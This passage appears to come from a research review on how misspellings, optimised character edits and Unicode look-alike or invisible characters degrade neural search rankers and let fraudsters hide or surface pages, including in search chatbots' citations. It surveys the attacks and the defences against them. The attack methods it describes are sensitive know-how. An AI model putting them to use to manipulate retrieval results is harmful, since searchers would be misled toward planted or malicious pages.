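| RankSVM | 0.254 | 20.8% | 46.4% |
| LambdaMART | 0.271 | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| DSSM | 0.122 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| DRMM | 0.134 | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| Conv-KNRM | 0.172 | 11.1% | 20.8% |
| Duet | 0.139 | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| BERT | 0.280 | 27.6% | 50.8% |
| ColBERT | 0.336 | 26.1% | 51.2% |

ColBERT's published score after one edit, 0.2605, implies a drop of 22.5%, so either the score or the reported 26.1% drop is wrong. The drop rates probably understate the effect on a complete search system, because every model reordered a fixed list of 100 candidates. In a complete system, an edit can also make the first stage miss the relevant document, as happened with "sydeny climate".

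Wu and colleagues conclude that DSSM, Duet and Conv-KNRM are robust to query attacks. They attribute DSSM's robustness to its use of short groups of letters, because a misspelled word still shares most of these groups with the correct one. Duet partly relies on learned vectors, in which an imperfect pattern can still resemble the right one. They add that all three models work with groups of characters, but Conv-KNRM's groups are sequences of words.

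Their experiment with word edits gives another reason to doubt the explanation. They inserted a word, deleted one or replaced one with a random word. DSSM lost 1.0%, Duet 4.8% and Conv-KNRM 11.0%, almost exactly what they had lost to character edits, while BERT lost 31.0% and ColBERT 33.9%. Although shared letters can explain why "climaet" still works in place of "climate", they can't explain why deleting "climate" altogether would lower the scores of DSSM and Duet so little. These two models probably depend very little on any single word of the query. A model that ignored the query completely would be useless but would have a drop rate of 0. Even after two edits, all three robust models scored slightly below BERT, and LambdaMART scored highest, at 0.210.

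BM25 lost 23.3% to a character edit and 24.3% to a word edit. Similar losses are expected, because its formula treats a misspelled word as a missing one.

Wu and colleagues' function a picks the word, the operation and the letter at random, without using the model, although they call these edits an attack. They introduce robustness in terms of worst-case performance, but the table shows the average damage from random edits. Their example of a query attack is a user mistyping a word.

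The term is commonly used this way. *A Study on the Efficiency and Generalization of Light Hybrid Retrievers* (2022) lists six "adversarial attacks" on queries, including replacing characters and deleting a random word, but does not describe choosing any of them for the harm they do. Other studies use more neutral terms. *RARE* (2025), a benchmark for systems that retrieve text for language models, calls its character edits and typos "perturbations". *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* simulates typos by making five altered versions of each query.

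### Edits that an agent learns to choose

Halder's (2025) master's dissertation at the Indian Statistical Institute, *Exploring Character-level Attacks on Neural Ranking Models*, used reinforcement learning to optimise the edits. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a reward for each and gradually favours those that earn more. Halder compared three standard algorithms. DQN learns to predict the reward of each action, PPO adjusts the probabilities with which it picks actions, and A2C combines the two ideas.

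The agent can delete a character or swap two neighbouring ones, up to five times per query. Halder left out insertions and substitutions because random ones often look less like human typos. The agent's input briefly describes each word or word piece in the query, including whether it is a very common word and whether it belongs to a name. After each edit, a small re-ranker called MiniLM reorders 25 passages, and the agent receives a reward of 20 × (1 − tau), where tau compares the new order with the original. Some versions also reduced the reward for editing very common words and increased it for editing names, nouns, adjectives or adverbs.

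An attack counts as successful if tau falls below 0.5. Since 25 passages form 300 pairs, more than 75 pairs have to change their order. Halder trained the agents on 43 queries from the 2019 Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, and tested them 50 times on each of the 54 queries from the 2020 track. The best agents then attacked CharacterBERT, a model that reads words letter by letter, without any further training. The success rates were:

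| Model under attack | PPO | DQN | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, reward for tau only | 86.9% | 83.6% | 81.6% |
| MiniLM, best reward for each agent | 88.2% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| CharacterBERT | 37.6% | 39.7% | 39.9% |
| CharacterBERT trained to ignore typos | 12.5% | 13.2% | 13.8% |

Halder concludes that edits do more harm when they target important words, and that this targeting carries over from one model to another. Some edits moved or deleted a space, as in "wisdo mtooth" and "definition oflaudable". These mislead CharacterBERT because it splits the query into words before it processes their letters.

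These results are weak evidence of what optimisation adds. The dissertation describes a baseline with one random deletion or swap per query but gives no results for it, so there is nothing to compare the 90% with. The attack also allows up to five edits, although the stated aim was one or two, and that many may disturb the ranking a good deal wherever they fall. It is also unclear whether the agent chooses where to edit. One part of the dissertation describes edits at chosen positions, but the description of the implementation lists only two actions, "delete" and "transpose", with the deletion at a random position. If the second description is right, the agent mainly chooses between two kinds of random edit.

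As the four-passage example showed, the measure of success counts a reshuffle of equally good passages as much as the loss of the best one, and Halder does not report how far nDCG fell under attack. The rates for CharacterBERT come from agents trained against a different model, so an attacker who trained against CharacterBERT directly might do better.

Few other papers study optimised character edits to text queries, and most related attacks change something else. *One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by Halder, promotes a document by changing a word in it. *DeRAG* (2025) misleads dense retrievers by adding an optimised string to the end of the prompt.

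The attack in *GraphRAG-LTM* edits the query by replacing whole words with synonyms. It submits a candidate query, checks the ranks and keeps the replacement if the original results have become less prominent and the query's meaning is still similar enough. It stops when it reaches its limit on replacements or when no permitted change helps. An attacker could use the same procedure with misspellings instead of synonyms, since it needs only the ranked list from the search engine.

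*Robustness in Both Domains* contains the closest published test, which uses text queries to search for images. It tests CLIP, a model that gives texts and images vectors in the same space, against edits that Charmer selects. An edit cannot create a new English word, which rules out changes that turn the query into a request for something else. After two edits, models trained to withstand such attacks had recall about 10 points higher on average than standard CLIP models. If both kinds had similar recall on clean queries, the standard models must have lost at least about 10 points.

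### Trying every single edit

An attacker making one edit to a query can try every possible edit, without a trained agent or a clever search. A string of 30 letters, about the length of a six-word query, allows 1,615 single edits, counted the same way as for "sydney": 750 substitutions, 30 deletions, 806 insertions and 29 swaps. Allowing all 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, including spaces and punctuation, raises the total to 5,824.

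Trying every edit is practical because the index stays fixed. For a dense retriever, each trial means encoding one short query and searching the stored passage vectors. Doing this for all 6,980 test queries in the MS MARCO passage collection would take about 11.3 million encodings. Building the index takes a similar number, since the engine has to encode each of the 8.8 million passages once, and most passages are much longer than a query. The 11.3 million searches would probably take more computation than the encoding. To run fewer searches, a researcher could first compute only the relevant passage's score for each edit, then run a full search for the edits that lower it most, though this might miss the worst edit. Testing a random sample of a few hundred queries would also be enough.

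Re-rankers need more compute per trial because they process every candidate passage again with each edited query, but Halder's test was small enough for an exhaustive search. A query of 30 characters allows 59 deletions and swaps, so trying each of them on 54 queries with 25 passages means scoring about 80,000 pairs of query and passage. Trying every sequence of two edits would have taken at most 4.7 million pairs. By comparison, each agent trained for 300,000 steps, and the re-ranker scored 25 passages at every step, for a total of 7.5 million pairs. Halder could therefore have found the exact worst case for one and two edits with less compute than it took to train one agent. However, a trained agent can attack new queries with few trials.

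The number of possible edits grows quickly once the attacker may use all four operations more than once. Two successive edits to a 30-letter string allow about 2.6 million combinations. *Robust Encodings* (2020) considers attackers who may edit every word once, between its first and last letters, and finds 431,842,320 variants of "the movie was miserable". An attacker can instead add edits one at a time, as Pruthi and colleagues did. This takes a little over 3,200 trials for two edits but can miss the most damaging pair.

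### What random edits can and cannot tell

The drop rate from random edits is a lower limit on the worst-case drop rate for the same set of permitted edits, because the worst edit does at least as much harm as the average one. In Wu and colleagues' test, random edits cut BERT's score by 27.6%, so an attacker choosing from the same edits could cut it by at least that much. The figure doesn't set an upper limit, because the most harmful edits may be too rare to appear in a random sample.

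Trying more random variants of a query helps an attacker only a little. If 16 of the 1,615 single edits to a query push the relevant passage out of the first ten results, five random variants have about a 5% chance of including one of them, and ten have about a 10% chance. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) found that a typo's effect on a dense retriever depends on which word it is in, so an attacker can do better than random just by choosing which word to edit.

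Testing with random edits also can't show which of two models is safer against an attacker. A model that does slightly worse on many edits may have the same drop rate as one that fails completely on a few, but the second is much easier to attack. For the same reason, a defence that halves the average damage may leave the worst edit for each query just as damaging.

Better figures would take little extra work. Zhuang and Zuccon average their results over ten random versions of the queries, and the same runs could also supply the worst result for each query. That would still underestimate the worst case, but by less than the average does. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (2018) bases its definitions on the smallest change to a document that alters a ranking. The equivalent for queries would be the smallest number of edits that removes the relevant passage from the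 first ten results. Trying all 1,600 or so single edits would show, for each query, whether that number is one.

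## Look-alike characters, invisible characters and misspellings planted by others

Researchers have documented two ways in which another person can profit from the characters in a user's search query, even though people normally type their own queries and have no reason to sabotage them if they want good results. In the first, the user copies text that somebody else prepared and pastes it into the search box. In the second, the user accidentally misspells a query, and the search returns malicious pages for that misspelling.

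### One appearance, several encodings

Computers store each character as a number, which is assigned by Unicode, the standard behind nearly all text on the web. A font turns the numbers into shapes on the screen. Different numbers can produce the same shape, so two strings may look identical to a person but share none of the numbers that a program compares. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) used this mismatch to attack search engines.

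The simplest attack uses homoglyphs, which are different characters that look alike. The Latin and Cyrillic "a" are an example. Unicode gives them different codes because they belong to different alphabets. Other attacks use invisible characters, which take up no space on the screen. Most of these have legitimate uses. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner, for example, control whether neighbouring letters connect in scripts such as Persian. Reordering controls exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left and often appear in the same line as English. They set the direction in which characters are displayed, so the order on the screen can differ from the order in memory. Boucher and colleagues also tried old control characters that delete their neighbours, but these are less useful to an attacker because they leave visible traces in most browsers.

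A homoglyph is a substitution and an invisible character is an insertion, so both fit the edit operations used for typos, but the reader can't see them. An attacker who misspells words has to keep the edits few, or people will stop understanding the text. Boucher (2024) points out in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that this limit doesn't apply to edits the reader can't see, so the attacker can alter every character without making the text harder to read.

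### What a pasted query brings up

*How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, illustrates the attack with a fraudster who promotes a bogus drug on social media. A sensible person would look the drug up before buying it, and the first page of results would normally be genuine medical sites. But the fraudster writes the drug's name with an unusual character, both in the social media posts and on websites set up for the purpose. People who copy the name into a search engine find those websites. Regulators would have trouble finding them because they would type the name, which brings up the ordinary results.

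The BM25 formula shows why this can work. An engine that compares encodings treats the altered name as a separate word, which adds nothing to the scores of the genuine medical pages but a lot to those of the planted pages, because so few documents contain it. The fraudster doesn't have to outrank established sites, which Boucher and colleagues assume to be impossible, or know which engine the victim uses. The fraudster also doesn't have to search for the most harmful edit, as an attacker on a classifier must, because any encoding that the engine treats as a different word will work if the planted pages use it too.

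The attack fails against anyone who retypes the name or goes straight to a source they trust. But it only needs some users to paste the name, and people are more likely to paste a long drug name than a short word. Hiding a page can also be a goal in itself. Boucher and colleagues mention court disclosures and patents, which somebody may have to publish but would prefer nobody to find.

### Tests on Google, Bing and Elasticsearch

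Boucher and colleagues made their test pages by copying articles from Simple Wikipedia, an edition of the encyclopedia in easy English, and altering the text throughout, using one technique per copy. Elasticsearch is open-source software, so they could load all 224,219 articles into it in every version. Google and Bing index only what their crawlers pick up, so the researchers built a website for them with 100 articles in eight versions each, including an unaltered control. After a year of trying, they had not got all the pages into Google's index, and Bing indexed fewer than Google.

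They measured two rates. The hiding rate is the share of altered pages that are missing from the first page of results when somebody searches for the ordinary title. The surfacing rate is the share that appear there when the query is the title in the same altered form. The fraudster needs both rates to be high. Boucher's thesis gives them for each engine:

| Change to the text | Google: hidden / surfaced | Bing: hidden / surfaced | Elasticsearch: hidden / surfaced |
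|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0% / 39% | 2% / 98% | 1% / 98% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% / 97% | 100% / 71% | 100% / 99% |
| Reordering controls | 100% / 98% | 79% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| Zero-width space | 100% / 45% | 100% / 87% | 100% / 0% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% / 34% | 100% / 73% | 100% / 99% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% / 45% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 99% |

Google had evidently done something about the two joiners, since pages containing them came up for ordinary queries almost every time. It had no such protection against homoglyphs and reordering controls. Bing treated nearly every altered page as different from the original. Its surfacing rates vary more, which Boucher and colleagues put down to the smaller number of indexed pages. (The summary in their paper subtracts the control's rate, so homoglyphs on Bing appear there as −27%, although the attack worked on 71% of the pages.)

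The 39% for Google's control looks odd, because an unaltered title should find an unaltered page. Boucher and colleagues suspect that Google treated the unaltered copy and the two copies with joiners as duplicates and showed one at random. The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. The three copies' surfacing rates add up to 118%, and they would add up to 100% if Google always showed exactly one of the three.

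In these tests Google and Bing searched only the researchers' own website. An altered page competed with a few hundred others at most, so the surfacing rates don't show how well it would do against the whole web. A separate experiment did use the whole web. Boucher and colleagues took 100 yes-or-no questions, altered them at one to nine random positions and compared the results with those for the original question. Their measure, the disruption potential, is

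1 − (results that appear in both lists) / (results for the original query)

The measure is 0.7 if three of ten results remain after the edit. Unlike Kendall's tau, it ignores the order of the results, so an edit that reversed the whole first page would count as harmless.

With nine changes, homoglyphs replaced 77% of the results on Google and 88% on Bing, and reordering controls replaced 99% and 98%. Three reordering changes replaced about 90% of Google's results. Zero-width joiners again had almost no effect on Google (2%) but replaced 86% of the results on Bing. The changes were placed at random, so an attacker who chose the positions might need fewer.

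Most of the new results were not sinister. Wikipedia appeared most often, followed by the research network ResearchGate. Some strange pages appeared repeatedly, including a broken PDF from NASA that came up for 59 queries. Several of the others were documents whose words had been split into single letters. Presumably the reordered queries had been split in the same way and matched them letter by letter. Boucher and colleagues did not check whether any of the pages belonged to a disinformation campaign, so the experiment is no evidence that anyone was using the attack.

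They also gave the article titles to two chatbots that search the web, Google's Bard and Bing's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Homoglyphs changed 93% of the sources that Bing's chatbot cited and all of Bard's. Reordering controls changed all the sources for both, while the other techniques changed between 18% and 40%. This shows that an attacker could disturb the answers. The experiment did not test the harder question of whether an attacker could also get a planted page cited.

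### Mapping the variants back

Search engines can defend against these attacks by converting altered text to its ordinary form. Converting only the query protects a user who pastes an altered one, because the search then returns the ordinary results instead of the planted pages. To find a patent that someone tried to hide by altering its text, the engine must also convert pages when it indexes them.

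Unicode normalisation replaces equivalent encodings of text with a single one. The Unicode Consortium distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as "ü" as one character or as "u" followed by a separate diaeresis. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers circled digits, full-width letters, superscripts and fractions, among others. Each kind has one normalisation form that joins letters and accents and one that splits them, making four forms in all. Compatibility normalisation can lose meaning, for example by turning 2⁹ into 29.

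Neither kind of normalisation merges the Latin and Cyrillic "a", because they are different letters that look the same. Normalisation also leaves the zero-width characters and reordering controls in place, so it would have stopped few of the changes in the table above. *Equivalence, Mapping, and Normalization* (Dürst, 2020) lists "accidental graphical similarities" as a separate kind of mapping, for which the Unicode Consortium publishes a table of confusable characters.

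This table maps about 6,565 characters to characters they resemble, according to the developer paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A program uses it to compute a "skeleton" for each string, and two strings with the same skeleton look alike. According to RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable*, the program normalises the string, removes invisible characters, replaces the confusable ones and normalises again.

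The table of confusables is meant for detecting deception, and an engine that used it to rewrite ordinary text would get some words wrong. Compatibility normalisation converts the long "ſ" of eighteenth-century printing to "s", its modern form, but the table maps it to "f", which it resembles. "Congreſs" becomes "Congress" by the first method and "Congrefs" by the second, so using the table would make searches of old books worse. paultendo counts 31 characters on which the two disagree. Confusion also arises within one alphabet, because in some fonts the small "l", the capital "I" and the digit "1" are hard to tell apart. Fraudsters were already using this in 2000 with "paypai". But an engine that treated the three as one character could no longer distinguish "Ill" from "111".

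Invisible characters rarely matter in English, so removing them is easy, but in other languages they can be part of the spelling. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a sequence of letters means "names of", but with a zero-width non-joiner in it, it means "a letter". An engine that deletes these characters everywhere would merge the two expressions. The usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a zero-width joiner, and without it the first syllable looks wrong. In Boucher and colleagues' test, Google tolerated joiners in English text, but it may well treat Persian differently.

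The Unicode Consortium wrote its security rules for identifiers such as web addresses, where a system can forbid a doubtful character. Search queries are ordinary text, and people need to write them as their language requires. For identifiers that allow invisible joiners, the Consortium recommends accepting a joiner only between letters whose appearance it can change. A search engine could apply the same rule, though it would need rules for each script.

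For some languages, mapping variants together would help even if there were no attackers. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, writers can enter the characters of a word in different orders and get the same word on the screen. *Khmer Word Search* (2021) gives the example of the word for "property", which has three such spellings. If a query uses one of them, a search engine that compares encodings will miss pages that use the other two.

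Boucher also tested a defence that needs no table. A program draws the text as an image, then converts the image back into text with optical character recognition, the technique used on scanned pages. This removes anything that isn't visible in the image. Boucher tried it on an English-to-French translation system, with 500 altered sentences for each attack technique. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the recognition program sometimes misreads the image.

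That 6.2% cannot be assumed to hold for search, where one misread letter in a two-word query could do more damage than in a sentence. The method also has a basic difficulty with several alphabets, because an image of a Cyrillic "а" doesn't show that the letter is Cyrillic and the program has to guess from the letters around it. However, it might handle Persian better than blanket deletion does, since the non-joiner changes the visible shape of the word.

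Checking for mixed alphabets takes less computation. Bilingual people often mix languages within a sentence but seldom mix alphabets within a word, so a search engine could convert a mixed word to the alphabet that most of its letters come from. Boucher warns against discarding such words, because an attacker could then use the filter to remove words. The check misses look-alikes from the same alphabet and words written entirely in another alphabet that resemble a familiar word.

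Because a person enters the query, the engine can also highlight suspicious characters and let the user decide what to do. Boucher and colleagues regard this as the easiest defence to add to an existing engine. It would also have to allow for normal Persian and Sinhala text, or people writing those languages would see so many warnings that they would learn to ignore them.

Boucher and colleagues informed both commercial search companies before publishing, and their figures describe the engines as of 2023. A related case suggests that repairs can be slow. The group had earlier reported the same weakness in translation systems and other language software, and more than two years later Boucher found virtually no changes except in Google Translate, which had become robust to homoglyphs and invisible characters but was still vulnerable to reordering controls.

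### Misspellings with pages waiting for them

The second way to profit from a query is to exploit typing mistakes, which doesn't require the user to copy anything. *Measuring and Analyzing Search Engine Poisoning of Linguistic Collisions* (Joslin, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied malicious pages that appear when people mistype a search term.

Search engines correct many typos, but how they handle each one depends on their confidence in the correction. Google automatically showed the results for "adobe" when the query was "adoeb". For "adobec" it included results for the likely correction, and for "adube" it only suggested an alternative. An engine can't safely correct every unusual string, since the user may have meant to type it. "Cilis", for instance, is one deletion away from the drug name Cialis, but it is also a word in Esperanto. Joslin and colleagues call such a case a linguistic collision.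 The engine treats the misspelling as a legitimate word and does not correct it, so whoever has a page that matches it gets the visitor.

To find these words, they started from search terms in 13 categories, including drugs, gambling, food and cars, and from the names of 10,000 popular websites. They covered English on Google and Chinese on Baidu, China's largest search engine. For English, they generated every misspelling one edit away, allowing substitutions only from neighbouring keys, and added versions with a wrong vowel. Chinese needs a different method because people usually type the pronunciation in Latin letters and then choose the characters. The same letters can stand for mahjong or sesame sauce, so choosing the wrong characters often produces another correct word.

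Submitting every candidate misspelling to a search engine would have taken too long for the full list of websites, and dictionaries miss many of the words that engines accept. Joslin and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on dictionary words to predict each letter from the ones before it. If the network gives a misspelling a high probability, the misspelling looks like a word, and the engine is more likely to accept it. On the 1,000 most popular websites, for which they did submit every candidate, choosing candidates with the network was 2.84 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

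They submitted 1.77 million candidates in total. The engines left 15.2% of the English misspellings and 7.7% of the Chinese ones uncorrected. Of these uncorrected misspellings, 1.19% had at least one address from a public blacklist of malicious sites among the first ten results. If these rates hold for all the candidates, roughly 1,600 to 3,200 misspellings returned such an address. Most of the sites that appeared frequently made their money from malicious advertising, and pages under a single domain appeared in 732 of the searches.

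Terms for drugs, gambling and adult content led to blacklisted pages four times as often as the others, which suggests a motive for targeting the misspellings. But these subjects also attract malicious pages when spelled correctly, and a page stuffed with random words can match a typo by chance. The 1.19% is therefore not a reliable measure of deliberate traps. It may also be too low, because a blacklist contains only sites already identified as malicious.

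The name "linguistic collision" also suggests more foreign words than the study found. Google Translate identified 57% of the colliding misspellings as English, and the next most common language, Arabic, accounted for under 3%. Identifying the language of a single short word is unreliable, so some of the misspellings identified as English may not belong to any language.

Phone users are at greater risk than other users. In English, phones accounted for 57% of searches for the correctly spelled terms but 85% of searches for the misspellings that led to malicious pages. In Chinese, the figures were 60% and 79%. Small keyboards cause more typing mistakes, which may explain much of the difference.

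These misspellings don't fit neatly into either random or optimised edits, because the user makes the edit by accident but an attacker may have chosen it in advance. The attacker wants a misspelling that many people make and the engine doesn't correct, but frequent errors such as "albert einstien" are the easiest for an engine to learn to correct. Traps are therefore more likely to work with rarer misspellings, and Joslin and colleagues found malicious results for less popular websites all the way down their list of 10,000.

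An engine could close many of these gaps by correcting queries more aggressively, but it would also change queries that people had typed as they intended. For example, someone searching in Esperanto would get results about Cialis. Taking the user's language into account would reduce that harm, but would help less with the many collisions that look like English. Blacklists avoid the problem by removing the malicious page and leaving the query unchanged, but they work only after someone has reported the page.

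## How much ranking quality a misspelled query loses

Most misspellings do harm by making the search results worse, not by leading users to a malicious page. Researchers have measured this effect since 2021, nearly always with random edits, so their figures describe the average loss.

### BM25, a dense retriever and a re-ranker on the same typos

Zhuang and Zuccon compared three rankers on the 6,980 test queries of MS MARCO, using each query as it stood and with five kinds of typo, always in a single word. The re-ranker reordered the passages that the dense retriever had found for the same query, misspelled or not. Recall in the table is Recall@1000:

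| Queries | BM25, MRR@10 | Dense retriever, MRR@10 | Re-ranker, MRR@10 | BM25, recall | Dense retriever, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.187 | 0.296 | 0.379 | 85.7% | 94.0% |
| Insertion | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.257 | 69.3% | 71.1% |
| Deletion | 0.118 | 0.154 | 0.257 | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Substitution, any letter | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.250 | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| Substitution, neighbouring key | 0.117 | 0.137 | 0.246 | 69.1% | 70.2% |
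| Swap | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.240 | 70.2% | 70.5% |
| Average with a typo | 0.120 | 0.141 | 0.250 | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| Drop rate | 36% | 52% | 34% | 19% | 24% |

The dense retriever loses the most ranking quality. A single typo in the query cuts its lead over BM25 from 0.109 to 0.021, which removes most of the reason to use it. The kind of typo matters little, though the dense retriever loses slightly less from deletions than from other typos.

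Zhuang and Zuccon compared the rank of the first relevant passage for each query with and without typos, and about 300 of the 6,980 queries ranked it higher with typos. The typo in those queries was usually in an unimportant word, while in the queries that did worse it was often in a word essential to what the user wanted.

The re-ranker suffers from a typo twice. It has to judge passages against a misspelled query, and it receives a worse list to start with, because the dense retriever has already missed some of the right passages. A rough calculation separates the two effects. MS MARCO has about one relevant passage per query, so recall is close to the share of queries for which the re-ranker has anything to find. Dividing its MRR@10 by recall gives its average score on those queries alone:

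- clean queries: 0.379 / 0.940 = 0.403
- misspelled queries: 0.250 / 0.712 = 0.351

When the right passage is on the list, the re-ranker's score falls by only 13%. The chance that the passage is on the list falls by 24%, so about two thirds of the re-ranker's loss comes from the first stage. The dense retriever's score, calculated the same way, falls by 37%, from 0.315 to 0.198. The 13% and 37% figures probably understate the loss slightly, because the queries whose passage stays on the list are the ones the typo damaged least.

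*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (Penha, Câmara and Hauff, 2021) tests a system in which BM25 picks 100 candidates and a re-ranker orders them. Altering the queries in several ways, including misspellings, lowered nDCG@10 by about 20% on average. When BM25 received the original query and only the re-ranker received the altered one, the loss was 9%, so the first stage accounts for about half the loss or more. These figures are averages over all the kinds of alteration, and the split for misspellings alone may be different.

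A longer candidate list does not eliminate the loss in ranking quality from misspellings. With misspelled queries, BM25 found 25% of the relevant documents in its first 100 results and 48% in its first 1,000. Even with the longer list, the BERT re-ranker ranked documents worse for misspelled queries than for the originals.

### Which word the typo is in

In *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022), Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas measured how much it matters which word is misspelled. They trained a BERT-based dense retriever on clean questions and tested it on questions with typos placed in three ways. The first allowed typos in any word, and the second excluded stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of".

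The third test put typos only in phrases that appear in both the question and the passage that answers it. In "Who was the president of the united states during wwi?", the phrase is "president of the united states", because it appears word for word in a passage about Woodrow Wilson. Such phrases are usually names of people, places or things, and they are the most useful for telling the right passage from the others.

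They used MS MARCO and Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google's search logs with answers in Wikipedia. For Natural Questions the table gives the share of questions with the answer somewhere in the first 20 passages:

| Typos in | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | Drop rate | MS MARCO, Recall@1000 | Natural Questions, answer in first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No words | 0.281 | – | 93.4% | 78.2% |
| Any words | 0.151 | 46% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
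| Words other than stopwords | 0.118 | 58% | 66.2% | 55.5% |
| Phrases shared with the passage | 0.105 | 63% | 59.7% | 53.4% |

Most of the extra damage comes from misspelling only words that are not stopwords. Targeting the shared phrases adds less, at least to the loss of MRR@10. An outside attacker does not know which passage is correct but can easily spot a name in a query, so the third test reasonably approximates an attacker who picks the most informative word and changes its letters at random.

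Each word had a 20% chance of being changed, which comes to slightly more than one word in an average MS MARCO query. If the changes were independent, about a quarter of six-word queries in the first test would have had no typo, and the loss for queries that did have one would be larger than 46%.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also sorted the misspelled words by how often they occur in the training questions. The rarer the word, the fewer relevant passages the retriever found in its first 50 results. They use this to explain the results for shared phrases, since the names in test questions are often new to the model, while words such as "who" and "where" recur across questions. But rare words also tend to carry most of a question's meaning, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of rarity in training.

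A word's importance was its idf, the rarity weight that BM25 uses, divided by the total idf of all the words in the question. For example, if the five words of "where was president lincoln born" had invented idf values of 1, 0.5, 4, 6 and 3.5, the total would be 15, so "lincoln" would have an importance of 0.4 and "was" about 0.03.

Deleting the misspelled words before the search worked well when those words were unimportant. When they were important, the retriever did better with the misspelled words left in. A dense retriever can therefore still use some of the information in a misspelled name, which BM25 usually cannot.

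### Typos beside other ways of changing a query

Rankers may also lose quality when users word the same request differently, so testing misspellings alone can't show whether spelling is a particular problem. Penha and colleagues compared misspelling a query with paraphrasing it, shortening it to keywords and reordering its words. They used 43 queries from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track and 200 longer questions from the ANTIQUE collection. Annotators discarded altered queries that no longer meant the same or did not fit the intended type of change, which removed about half of the paraphrases.

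Misspellings reduced ranking quality the most. Averaged over seven rankers, they lowered nDCG@10 by 0.25 on the TREC queries, compared with 0.08 for paraphrases, 0.05 for keywords and less than 0.01 for a changed word order. In one of the worst cases, changing a single letter in the query "what is theraderm used for", so that the product name became "thrraderm", lowered BERT's score from 1 to 0.

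The table shows four of the seven rankers, with the three misspelling methods averaged. KNRM is a neural network from before BERT, and T5 is a language model from Google, used here as a re-ranker:

| Ranker | TREC, clean nDCG@10 | TREC, misspelled | TREC, drop rate | ANTIQUE, drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.480 | 0.250 | 48% | 30% |
| KNRM | 0.502 | 0.273 | 46% | 27% |
| BERT | 0.645 | 0.377 | 42% | 32% |
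| T5 | 0.700 | 0.446 | 36% | 23% |

All four rankers lose a lot of quality when the query is misspelled, but the better ones stay ahead. T5 with a misspelled query does almost as well as BM25 with a clean one. The three neural models get their candidates from BM25, which partly explains why their drop rates are similar.

Missing grades can't explain the losses. Ungraded documents count as irrelevant, so a ranker's score could fall if it found good documents that nobody had graded. But Penha and colleagues found slightly more graded documents in the first ten results after the queries were changed than before.

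On ANTIQUE, misspellings lower scores by only 0.08 on average. Penha and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions are longer, averaging 10.5 words compared with 5.5. That may be right, but all the rankers also score much lower on ANTIQUE even when queries are spelled correctly, so they have less to lose. As a percentage of the original score, the drop is 28% on ANTIQUE compared with 44%, a smaller gap than the threefold difference in absolute drops.

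Three years later, Hagen and colleagues tested newer dense retrievers on the same altered queries, including Ada v2, a commercial model, and E5-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model that was then the top model on a leading benchmark for text vectors. None was robust. Scores occasionally rose after a change, but every statistically significant difference was a loss. On ANTIQUE, however, reducing questions to keywords did more harm than misspelling them. BERT showed a similar pattern in the earlier results, losing 36% when a program rewrote ANTIQUE questions as short titles and 32% when they were misspelled.

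Hagen and colleagues also measured how far each change moved the query's vector. They used the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction. The raw numbers can mislead, because some models give even unrelated texts similar vectors. In one of their models, two unrelated texts had an average similarity of 0.71. They therefore rescaled the similarity:

adjusted similarity = (similarity − μ) / (1 − μ)

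where μ is the average for unrelated texts. In that model, a query and its misspelling with a raw similarity of 0.90 would have an adjusted similarity of only 0.66. Changes of word order and paraphrases generally moved the vectors least. AnglE, a retriever based on the large version of BERT, kept its vectors steadier than the other models for every kind of change except typos.

E5-Mistral takes a written instruction along with the query, but an instruction to fix typos before retrieving gave no significant improvement over the one its developers recommend. Asking a retriever to correct the spelling evidently doesn't make it do so, since it outputs a vector rather than a corrected query.

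### Why the losses differ between papers

BM25 uses the same formula in all of these experiments, apart from its two constants, so nearly all of the variation in its drop rate must come from differences between the tests. After one typo, the drop rate is 36% in Zhuang and Zuccon's test, 48% and 30% on the two collections that Penha and colleagues used, and 23% in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

The studies differ in which words can receive a typo. Zhuang and Zuccon's 2021 generators skip words of up to three letters but can still misspell "what" or "does", which often does no harm. Penha and colleagues exclude all stopwords, so every typo is in a word related to the subject. In Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas's results, excluding stopwords raised the drop rate from 46% to 58% with the same retriever and queries.

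The measured loss also depends on the metric and the experimental set-up. MS MARCO queries usually have only one relevant passage, so nothing offsets the loss when a misspelling lowers its rank. The TREC queries have dozens each, and nDCG@10 still counts any that remain in the top ten. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, BM25 ranked a fixed list of candidates, so it could not lose the right document altogether. Drop rates from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which model is more robust.

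### Retrievers built from large language models

Since about 2024, the strongest dense retrievers have been large language models adapted to produce vectors instead of text. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues compared several of these models with two smaller retrievers of the older type, Contriever and BGE-M3. They misspelled the queries the same way Zhuang and Zuccon did and averaged the results over five random runs.

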